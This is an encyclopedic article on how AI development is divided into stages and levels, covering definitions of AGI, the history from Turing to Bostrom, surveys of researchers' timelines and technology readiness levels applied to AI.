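# Stages of AI development and readiness for advanced AI

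## What a stage of AI is, and what it means to be ready

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems for tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as learning, solving problems and making decisions. Since 1950, researchers, companies and governments have divided its development into stages so that they can compare systems, predict what comes next and decide when a rule or safeguard should apply. Some schemes have a single step, the point at which machines match people, while others have five or more. People also debate whether the world is ready for AI. Both discussions rely on a few terms that authors define differently, and some apparent disagreements about machines are actually about definitions.

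### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

AI is usually divided into three stages. *Narrow AI* is a system for one task or a clearly bounded set of tasks, such as a chess program or a spelling checker. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that can do most cognitive tasks people can do, where "cognitive" excludes physical work such as cooking. *Superintelligence* (ASI) is a system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks.

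Even with these plain definitions, people classify the same product differently. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that most experts still consider ChatGPT narrow AI, like voice assistants such as Siri. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a classification from Google DeepMind, had already given ChatGPT its lowest grade of general system, for those that do about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, over a wide range of tasks. Much of the difference is over the word "narrow". O'Neill and colleagues define narrow AI as a system with a single narrow function, which does not obviously describe a program that drafts essays and writes code, but they seem to use the term for anything short of AGI.

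The threshold for AGI is usually described as "human-level", but Morris and colleagues point out that this phrase doesn't specify which tasks or which people it refers to. Their rating of DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, shows that the phrase also doesn't specify the conditions of use.

Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as "Expert", which requires performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults, because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. But their own rule compares a program only with adults who have the relevant skill, in this case people who can draw. Most people draw badly, so beating the general public is little evidence of how the program compares with working illustrators. The rating depends just as much on which tasks are tested. DALL-E 2 could paint a convincing landscape and then give a figure the wrong number of fingers,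 or fill a shop sign with illegible letters. The conditions of use matter too. Morris and colleagues suspect that in ordinary hands the program performed only at the level of the median skilled adult, since most users could not write the instructions that brought out its best work. Skilled users were selling such instructions on online marketplaces.

The sentence "DALL-E 2 draws at human level" is neither true nor false until someone specifies who instructs the model, what it draws, and which people it is compared with. A complete version might be "With instructions from a specialist, DALL-E 2 makes text-free illustrations that rank above those of nine in ten illustrators." That claim could be tested, but Morris and colleagues did not test it, and they describe their example ratings as approximations.

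### Performance, generality and autonomy

People discussing "advanced" AI tend to conflate three properties of a system. *Performance* is how well the system does a task, usually compared with people who have the skill. *Generality* is the range of tasks it can do. *Autonomy* is how far it acts without a person directing or approving each step.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has almost no generality, but Morris and colleagues rate its performance at that one task above that of the world's top scientists. The ChatGPT of 2023, by contrast, was broad but mostly mediocre. Autonomy differs from performance and generality because designers and users choose it. The same language model can summarise a file when someone asks, or run for hours on its own, and Morris and colleagues stress that a developer could build an AGI and still decide against letting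 it act alone. Greater capability makes more autonomy workable, and the risk a system poses depends on both.

Definitions of AGI often combine all three properties. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which sets minimum levels of autonomy, performance and generality together. The definition has no name for a system that meets only two of these requirements.

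Calling a system general can also hide how uneven its abilities are. A system has a *jagged profile* when it is very strong at some abilities and weak at others. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test framework covering ten cognitive domains on which GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57% overall. Models in this family did well at reading, writing and mathematics but poorly at storing long-term memories, so the overall score is a poor guide to any single ability.

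The most capable general-purpose systems of late 2026, called *frontier models*, are also jagged. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships between 9 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent composite of tests, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On 26 November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering. Scores also still depend on test conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 100% with an adapter for its provider's own software and 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to the test's organisers,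 quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. People still disagree about whether any such system amounts to AGI.

### Stage, level and threshold

Adolescence is a stage of life because it comes after childhood and before adulthood. A blood pressure of 140 is a level because it marks a position on a scale, whatever the patient's pressure was before. The pressure at which a doctor starts treatment is a threshold because reaching it requires action.

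Writers on AI often use "stage", "level" and "threshold" interchangeably. A *stage* is a named step that supposedly comes before or after other steps. A *level* is a position on a defined scale, whether or not systems pass through the levels in order. A *threshold* is a capability or quantity that triggers a duty or a decision.

Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence may turn out to be stages in the history of the field, but an individual system doesn't have to pass through them. AlphaFold reached the highest level of performance without being general, and further progress on proteins would not bring it closer to AGI. Morris and colleagues call their grades "levels" but also describe them as marking a path, and they warn that the speed of progress may vary from one level to the next. Nothing in their scheme supports expecting each step to take about as long as the last.

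Thresholds don't have to follow the order of the stages. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, note that dangerous abilities in hacking or biology may appear before AGI, however it is defined. For this reason, several AI companies tie their safeguards to particular abilities rather than to general intelligence. A regulator can also set a threshold on an input, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. Computing is easier to observe than capability, but Sarma and colleagues consider it a crude guide because the same amount can yield models of different ability and developers can arrange their work to stay under the threshold.

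### Three events behind one date

A forecast such as "AGI by 2030" can refer to any of three events, which Sarma and colleagues separate in their review of April 2026:

- *Existence*: a system with the capability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that developed it.
- *Use*: people and organisations have built the capability into widely used products or ways of working.
- *Societal change*: the capability begins to affect productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a scale that one can measure.

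Language models drafted most of the review's text, and its four authors directed and checked the work, so its details warrant some care. The distinction is conceptual and is useful because it clears up confusions.

Suppose a company builds a system in 2029 that does most cognitive work as well as people do, tests it for two years and starts selling it in 2031. Banks, hospitals and ministries then take more than a decade to rewrite their procedures, contracts and training around it, and employment statistics first change appreciably in 2045. A computer scientist who had predicted "AGI by 2030" and an economist who had predicted no major effect on labour until 2045 were both right. Sarma and colleagues use these forecasts to illustrate that computer scientists usually predict when a system will exist, while economists usually predict when it will affect the economy. Conversely, two people who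 both say "2040" may disagree by decades if one means a prototype and the other means a changed labour market.

But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition.

It is uncertain how long the gaps between the events will be. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster because a company can offer it worldwide at once over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system might speed up its own adoption, so they do not use the past gaps to predict those for AI. The 69-year gap between two forecasts in a 2023 survey of AI researchers is poor evidence of how long adoption takes. The median respondent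 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but labour to be fully automated only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the need for economic deployment, but elsewhere they count the same difference among the effects of question wording.

A developer can also choose to keep an existing capability from most people. PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had allowed only security customers it had approved to use GPT-6 Cyber, a model that found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

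Societal change is the hardest event to put a date on. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes mixed evidence in the latest report of AI100, a Stanford University project that reviews the state of AI every five years. In June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in other work. A study by Anthropic found slower hiring of young people in such occupations but no extra unemployment, and researchers found no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. This evidence could support saying either that the change has begun or that it has not.

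Different decisions require watching different events. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous before anyone sells it, so Sarma and colleagues want safety and security measures to apply once a capability exists. They think labour and education policy can respond to the economic effects, which leave more time for observation.

### Three questions about readiness

Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because deployment brings in legal, social and ethical hurdles unrelated to capability. This is a sensible simplification for a definition of AGI. But a hospital or a parliament still has to deal with those hurdles, and its readiness is how far it has got in doing so.

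*Does the technology work reliably outside the laboratory?* Engineers often answer this with technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from observed principles to a system proven in real operation. Test scores alone cannot answer it, because code can pass an automatic test without satisfying the person responsible for it. Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) gives AI agents a success rate of 96% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs. It adds that the people who maintain such software would have rejected about half of the passing fixes shown to them by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The article does not establish that the two figures concern the same agents, so one cannot simply halve the 96%.

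*Have people examined the ethical questions well enough to guide decisions?* This depends on how well the questions have been examined, so a technology can pass even if the conclusions are unfavourable. Some of the questions emerge only when people use the technology. Infobae describes an experiment, published in *Nature* in 2025, in which people could hand a task to an AI system with a general goal such as making more money. The share who behaved honestly fell from 95% to as little as 12%. Inspecting the software alone would not have revealed this, because the dishonesty arose from how people gave their instructions.

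Whether institutions and people can absorb advanced AI depends on law, schools, employers, public trust and the capacity to withstand harm. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the AI100 panel finds AI governance fragmented and that the public has almost no say in AI's development. Trust is also low. Infobae cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of experts, but 17% of the American public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Society may also demand more than technical competence. Morris and colleagues suspect that the public will not accept self-driving cars as safe until they drive better than every human, although a lower standard might be enough to do the driving well.

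Progress on one of these questions does not imply progress on the others, as schools show. In the United States, four in five high-school and college students use AI for schoolwork, according to Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026), which draws on Stanford's AI Index of April 2026. The tools evidently work well enough for students to want them, but only half of middle and high schools have a policy on their use, and just 6% of teachers find the rules clear. Even if models write better essays, someone still has to decide whether handing in an AI-drafted essay is cheating and explain that decision to the teachers who must apply it.

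## Human-level AI as a single threshold, 1950–2019

The first people to write seriously about the future of AI described one decisive step, the point at which a machine matches a person, rather than a series of stages. They argued over when it would come and what would follow. They treated intelligence as something like a single quantity, so a machine would fall short of people until it overtook them. No program of the 1950s or 1960s did enough things well enough to cast doubt on that assumption.

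### The imitation game and an early warning

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this threshold in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes the test as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, which had no agreed meaning. In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is the woman. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. In most later versions, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

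Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Random guessing would give the interrogator a 50% chance, so Turing did not expect the machine to be indistinguishable from a person. The hard disk of an ordinary desktop computer in 2000 held many times the storage he specified, but the software did not yet exist, and clear successes came only with the large language models of the 2020s.

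The imitation game is a weak threshold for human-level AI because five minutes of conversation covers few of the things people can do. The result also depends on the interrogator. Some users of ELIZA, a 1966 program that mostly turned their statements into questions, became convinced that it understood them.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned that people might correct a machine too late, even if it did not match them in ability. He accepted that people can in principle criticise and correct what a machine does, but thought a fast machine may finish acting before anyone has understood what it is doing. If people cannot interfere once the machine has started, Wiener argued, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they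 gave it is the one they really want.

Norbert Wiener concluded that human understanding of machines should develop at the same pace as the machines' performance. This is an early argument about readiness, and people's understanding can fall behind even a narrow system. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The software was nowhere near human-level intelligence, but it placed orders faster than the staff could work out what was wrong.

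### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the main reason for thinking that one step would decide everything. His argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
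2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that this machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought someone would more likely than not build one in the twentieth century.

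The first three lines are sound, since the third follows from the definition. The fourth follows only with further assumptions about how large each improvement is and how long it takes. Suppose the machine's first redesign adds 10 points of ability, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before because the easy improvements come first. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. In general, if each gain is *r* times the previous one, the total approaches 10/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1 and grows without limit when *r* is 1 or more. In this passage, Good gives no reason to expect *r* to be 1 or more.

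Whether ability explodes also depends on how long each redesign takes. If every redesign adds 10 points and takes a year, ability rises steadily by 10 points a year. If each redesign instead takes half as long as the last, starting from one year, an unlimited number fit into two years. A machine that thinks faster might well shorten the design work, but it would still have to wait for factories to make new chips and for experiments to finish, and those delays may not shrink at the same rate.

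The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing assumption in *The Singularity* (2010): an increase in intelligence has to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Whether it does is an empirical question, and more recent research on the path from AGI to superintelligence tries to estimate the answer.

Good's argument also starts at a later stage than people usually remember, with a machine that already far surpasses everyone and is therefore a superintelligence. A machine that only equalled a good engineer would add one more engineer to the team that built it. Developers could run thousands of copies, which might speed up the work a great deal, but Good did not make that argument, which depends on numbers and cost. His four lines are therefore not enough to support the popular claim that superintelligence must follow quickly once machines reach human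 level.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, attached dates to Good's idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, the year Google DeepMind's researchers gave ChatGPT the lowest grade for a general system on their scale.

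### How AGI got its name

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came into use while most AI researchers were building programs for single tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who was writing about nanotechnology and international security. In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase. He suggested it for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. Legg co-wrote the 2026 paper, so this part of the history is partly his own recollection.

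Of the two early definitions, only Gubrud's refers to human performance. He required systems to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and serve in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Goertzel and Pennachin required a reasonable degree of "self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created.

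A language model that can do most office work but stops learning when its training ends comes close to meeting Gubrud's definition. Whether it meets Goertzel and Pennachin's depends on whether picking up a new method within one conversation counts as learning, given that the model loses the method when the conversation ends.

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed replacing Turing's game with an employment test, in which machines have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The test measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. This turned the threshold into a scale, so researchers could report 10% or 40% without settling whether the machines were intelligent.

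Choosing the list of jobs is difficult. A list fixed in 2005 would include work that has since disappeared and omit work that has since appeared. If the list is updated every year, machines may never be able to do 100% of the jobs on it, because people move into whatever work machines cannot yet do. Nilsson's idea has nevertheless lasted, and OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", is a version of it.

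Sam Adams and eleven co-authors, including Goertzel, set out to draw a roadmap to AGI. Their *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) instead compares the field to a landscape that researchers enter from different sides, and it offers a set of test scenarios rather than a single route. A system might learn unfamiliar video games, acquire the skills of a preschool child, answer questions about a text, or go through school. In another scenario, taken from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot enters an unfamiliar American house and makes a cup of coffee.

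A system could do well in some scenarios and badly in others, and the roadmap gives no order for passing them. Language models did well at reading comprehension long before any robot could reliably make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A definition of AGI restricted to cognitive tasks excludes the coffee scenario, or at least its physical part.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, divided the stage beyond human-level AI into three forms. A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing organisation. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. A million copies of a competent engineer, for example, might design a power station in a day but still miss an idea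 that is beyond each of them. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually build the others, so he still expected a single decisive transition, though it might begin with any of the three.

By this time, "narrow" described the programs that existed, "general" described what Goertzel and Legg wanted to build, and "superintelligent" described Good's machine. Tim Urban's widely read essay *The AI Revolution* (2015), on the website Wait But Why, drew heavily on Bostrom and arranged these in order as three calibres of AI. The three categories are easy to remember but very uneven. A chess program and a language model that drafts contracts fall in the same stage, as long as neither is an AGI, and the scheme has no terms for the progress between them.

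### Sequences based on mechanism

Two other accounts from the same period sorted systems by how they work. John Launchbury, an office director at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, described three waves of AI in 2017:

- *Handcrafted knowledge*: experts write rules, and the program reasons with them. Tax software is an example. Such programs reason well within a narrow subject but cannot learn and cope badly with uncertainty.
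- *Statistical learning*: engineers choose a type of model and train it on data. The result classifies and predicts well but has little ability to reason or to understand context.
- *Contextual adaptation*: systems build models that explain how some part of the world works, and use them to reason and to learn from few examples.

Language models learn statistically from very large amounts of text, so they belong to the statistical learning wave in Launchbury's scheme. The scheme predicted that they would be fluent but reason poorly, and that better reasoning would need a different kind of system. Launchbury also predicted that learned systems would be impressive on average but unreliable in individual cases. This second prediction has held up well, since models still invent references and make elementary mistakes in otherwise expert work. Their jagged profiles are a version of the same problem.

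The prediction about reasoning did not hold. By 2020 language models could learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and by late 2026 the best of them scored 70% or more on unfamiliar interactive puzzles. These models have the same statistical foundations as their predecessors, though developers have also trained them on problems with checkable answers. Assigning them to the wave of contextual adaptation would preserve the scheme only by giving up its prediction, because Launchbury gave no test for deciding when a system has entered that wave.

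Arend Hintze, a researcher at Michigan State University, proposed four types of AI in an article for The Conversation in 2016. *Reactive machines*, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, respond to the present situation and keep no memories. *Limited-memory* machines, such as self-driving cars, use recent observations, for example the speed of the car ahead. Machines with *theory of mind* would understand that people have thoughts and feelings that affect what they do. *Self-aware* machines would form representations of themselves. Only the reactive and limited-memory types existed when Hintze wrote.

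Language models fit the limited-memory type fairly well, because they work from the text in front of them and learn nothing lasting from it. On Hintze's account, they should therefore have lacked theory of mind. The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of tasks that require recognizing that someone holds a false belief, about the same as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, had shown in 2023 that small changes to such tasks could make an earlier model fail.

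The combined evidence suggests that the models often predict what people believe, but leaves open whether they do it in a way Hintze would accept. Either way, the ability appeared without the new kind of memory that his sequence suggested would come first. His self-aware type is even harder to apply because it depends on whether a machine has an inner life. A machine could exceed people at every kind of work without anyone being able to tell whether it has one.

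### When researchers expect human-level AI

Surveys of researchers kept the single threshold and collected estimates of when AI would reach it. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a 2012–2013 survey of participants in conferences on AI theory and AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is close to Nilsson's test. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of reaching it by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Only 170 people answered, and many had gone to a conference on AGI because they already took the idea seriously.

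The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016 and 2022, it invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). From 2023 it drew on six publication venues. AI Impacts uses a much stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom. It defines *high-level machine intelligence* as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

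These are the years by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance, with the numbers of respondents from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts collected its latest survey answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10%), and then removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its names. The answers also predate every model released in 2025 and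 2026.

In 2016 respondents thought human-level AI was 45 years away, and in 2024 they thought it was 18 years away. The passage of time accounts for eight years of that 27-year drop. The other 19 reflect a change in respondents' views, most of which occurred between 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on a wider range of venues, so the samples before and after that shift are not strictly comparable.

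The gap between the two columns is much harder to explain. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet in 2023 it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues partly attribute the gap to the need for economic deployment, but that cannot explain it, because the definition only requires that such machines *could be built*.

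The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap. Respondents who dated high-level machine intelligence were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while those who dated full automation were not. The questions on full automation also came after others about particular occupations, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and respondents had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Sarma and colleagues report that even with one definition, different ways of asking can move the date by ten to fifteen years. These effects do not obviously add up to a gap of 69 years, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey still do not know why it is so large. In the latest round, the gap was 56 years.

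This makes 2047 and 2042 less solid than they look in headlines. They leave out the answers about occupations, an omission that AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) calls a bias. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both sets of answers from 2023 to get a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. It recommends quoting a range like this instead of a single median year. That seems right, since the median for tasks alone suggests an agreement that the same researchers did not show when asked about jobs.

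A Forecasting Research Institute panel, which answered in April and May 2026, gives later dates than AI Impacts for what looks like an easier target. Its members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting competitions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. AI Impacts includes physical work and requires the machine to be cheaper than people, so one would expect its date to be later.

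The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. People often quote 2050 without the condition, which makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). On the same condition, they gave a 75% chance by 2065, which implies about 60% overall, so the chance reaches 50% some time between those years. These estimates are rough because they multiply medians that may come from different people.

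The panel may also be too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would achieve 80% reliability on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the expected rise had already happened with more than seven months of the year left. Even if this forecast turns out too low, an error over eight months would be weak evidence about a date as distant as 2050.

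With a looser definition, the predicted dates are much earlier. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews conducted in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, without requiring it to meet a cost condition or cover every occupation. 22.3% of respondents said AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Yet 52.4% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 of the 103 researchers must therefore have said both that AGI existed or would arrive within five years and that it still required such a breakthrough.

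## Technology readiness levels and AI, 1974–2026

NASA, the American space agency, devised *technology readiness levels* (TRLs) to rate how far a technology, such as a spacecraft sensor, has been shown to work in the conditions it will meet. They differ from forecasts of human-level AI, which try to predict when a machine will be able to do something. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, drew up a first version with seven levels in 1974. NASA formalised the scale in 1989, according to the US Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), and John Mankins, also of NASA, described nine levels in a 1995 white paper. Defence agencies and the European Commission later adopted the scale to help decide which projects to fund, and the designers of ethics and societal readiness levels borrowed its format.

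The table condenses the criteria that Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, apply to AI.

| TRL | Name | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Published studies of the basic properties |
| 2 | Concept formulated | Analysis of a possible application, still speculative |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | Laboratory experiments on separate parts, with small data sets |
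| 4 | Validated in the laboratory | Parts that work together in a controlled setting |
| 5 | Validated in a relevant environment | Integrated parts tested in conditions close to real ones |
| 6 | Demonstrated in a relevant environment | A prototype that handles realistic problems in a faithful simulation |
| 7 | Prototype in an operational environment | A prototype that works in a real clinic or vehicle, for example |
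| 8 | Complete and qualified | A final version that meets its requirements and has any necessary licences |
| 9 | Proven in operation | A system that people have installed and use |

A level records what someone has demonstrated and in what setting, so a mediocre product in daily use can be at level 9 while a brilliant laboratory result is at level 4. If wide use reveals a safety flaw in a level 9 system, the owner may have to withdraw the system and reconsider its level.

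### Readiness and generality

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, applied the scale to AI in December 2020, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues revised that work in 2022. Their main difficulty was that a technology's level depends on how broadly it is described. Robots that vacuum floors are in many homes, so they are at TRL 9. A robot that also tidies away objects and wipes shelves while people and pets move around it would be at a much lower level, though both are "cleaning robots".

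They therefore rated each technology several times, at increasing layers of generality:

1. They chose example technologies from seven branches of AI, such as perception and planning.
2. They used each technology's history to define its layers, so that every layer covers all the tasks of the one below it and more.
3. For each layer, they looked for the most advanced system that any company or research team had produced by 2020, and gave the layer that system's TRL. They used the best system instead of the average because competitors quickly copy digital methods.
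4. They asked a panel of specialists to check the ratings, and drew error bars where the level was uncertain.

A *readiness-versus-generality chart* plots the results, with generality on the horizontal axis and TRL on the vertical axis. The line usually falls as generality increases. A steep drop suggests the next layer needs new fundamental research. A flatter line at middling TRLs suggests the basic methods exist, but safety, usability or public expectations are holding the product back. A technology in the top right corner would be both general and in real use, which Martínez-Plumed and colleagues regard as the condition for transforming society. The exact slope means little because both axes show ranks rather than measured distances. Splitting one difficult layer into three smaller ones would make the same technology's line fall more gently.

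These are their ratings for three technologies, leaving out two layers of translation in which a person does part of the work. An expert system is a program that reasons from specialists' knowledge.

| Technology | Narrow layer | Middle layer | Broad layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | Set written questions on one subject: 9 | Spoken questions on many subjects: 7–9 | Open-ended conversation that anticipates the user's needs: 1–3 |
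| Expert systems | Fixed knowledge of one field: 9 | Changing and uncertain knowledge of one field: 5–9 | Broad knowledge and common sense: 1 |
| Machine translation | Rough automatic translation: 9 | High quality in restricted subjects: 1–3 | High quality in any subject: 1 |

The ratings can change quickly. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues estimate that work towards spoken assistants was at TRL 3 to 7 in the 2000s. In the following decade, Apple's Siri and its competitors raised it to TRL 7 to 9.

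Across the examples, technologies reached high readiness only at low generality. *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021), the journal version of the first study, reports the same result. Part of this result follows from how the layers are defined. Each layer contains the one below, so any system that can handle a broad layer can also handle a narrower one, and readiness cannot rise as generality increases. The more informative finding is the size of the drop, which for assistants was from 9 to 3 at most.

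The individual ratings depend heavily on judgement. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated cars that need no driver under set conditions at TRL 4 to 7, most commonly 5. They said that none were on the market because the law did not yet support them, although they had also said that regulatory delays were outside the scope of the study. They also reported that Waymo had been running driverless taxis in the suburbs of Phoenix since late 2020, which should have led to a higher rating under their rule of rating the best system. The panel that checked the ratings was less independent than they suggest, since it included one of the authors, and most of its members worked at the Commission or the Polytechnic University of Valencia, as most of the authors did.

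### The general-purpose models of 2026

The broad layer for assistants required professional conversation on any topic, better reasoning, an understanding of irony and emotion, and some anticipation of what the user needs. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues still considered this a matter for research in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2026, people ask a single model about employment law, recipes and broken spreadsheets. According to Exame's account of Stanford's AI Index, generative AI reached 53% of the world's population within three years.

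Open-ended conversation has reached level 9, if level 9 means that a system is installed and in use. The rest of the layer is less advanced, including learning a user's routines, which products only approximate by storing notes that the model can read later. Someone who insists on the whole definition could give a lower rating.

Translation has improved too. Language models can produce a good draft translation of a contract, but if a translator corrects the draft before anyone signs it, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues would count it as human-assisted translation, which had already reached TRL 9. Only translations that people rely on without correction would be evidence that the broader layers have moved beyond TRL 1 to 3.

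High readiness is no longer limited to narrow systems, at least if readiness means deployment, but a gap in reliability remains. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues considered using benchmark scores to assign TRLs, and suggested requiring something like 99%, because the errors behind a lower score may all come from one kind of case. A face-recognition system that is right 70% of the time might fail on almost every noisy picture. Even the 96% that AI agents scored on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, would fall short of 99%. The same model can be at level 9 for drafting emails and at a much lower level for repairing software when nobody checks the repairs.

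### Readiness levels for machine learning

The general scale was not designed around training data, although data often decide whether a machine-learning system works. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, turned the scale into a development process with levels from 0 to 9. A project has to pass a *gated review* before it moves up a level, and the reviewers change as the project matures. Suppose a team wants to build software that flags fractures in X-rays:

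- *Levels 0 and 1*: the team works out the idea and tries it on sample or synthetic images, since getting hospital data can take months. The head of the laboratory reviews level 0, and other researchers review level 1. Messy code is acceptable.
- *Levels 2 and 3*: the team tests the model on public or simulated data, documents the results so that others can reproduce them, and then rewrites the code to make it more reliable. Engineers join the reviews at level 3.
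- *Level 4*: the team uses real scans of the kind the software will meet. It starts to measure things that matter to doctors, such as the number of false alarms, and discusses whether the model could harm or discriminate against patients. The reviewers also consider privacy and security.
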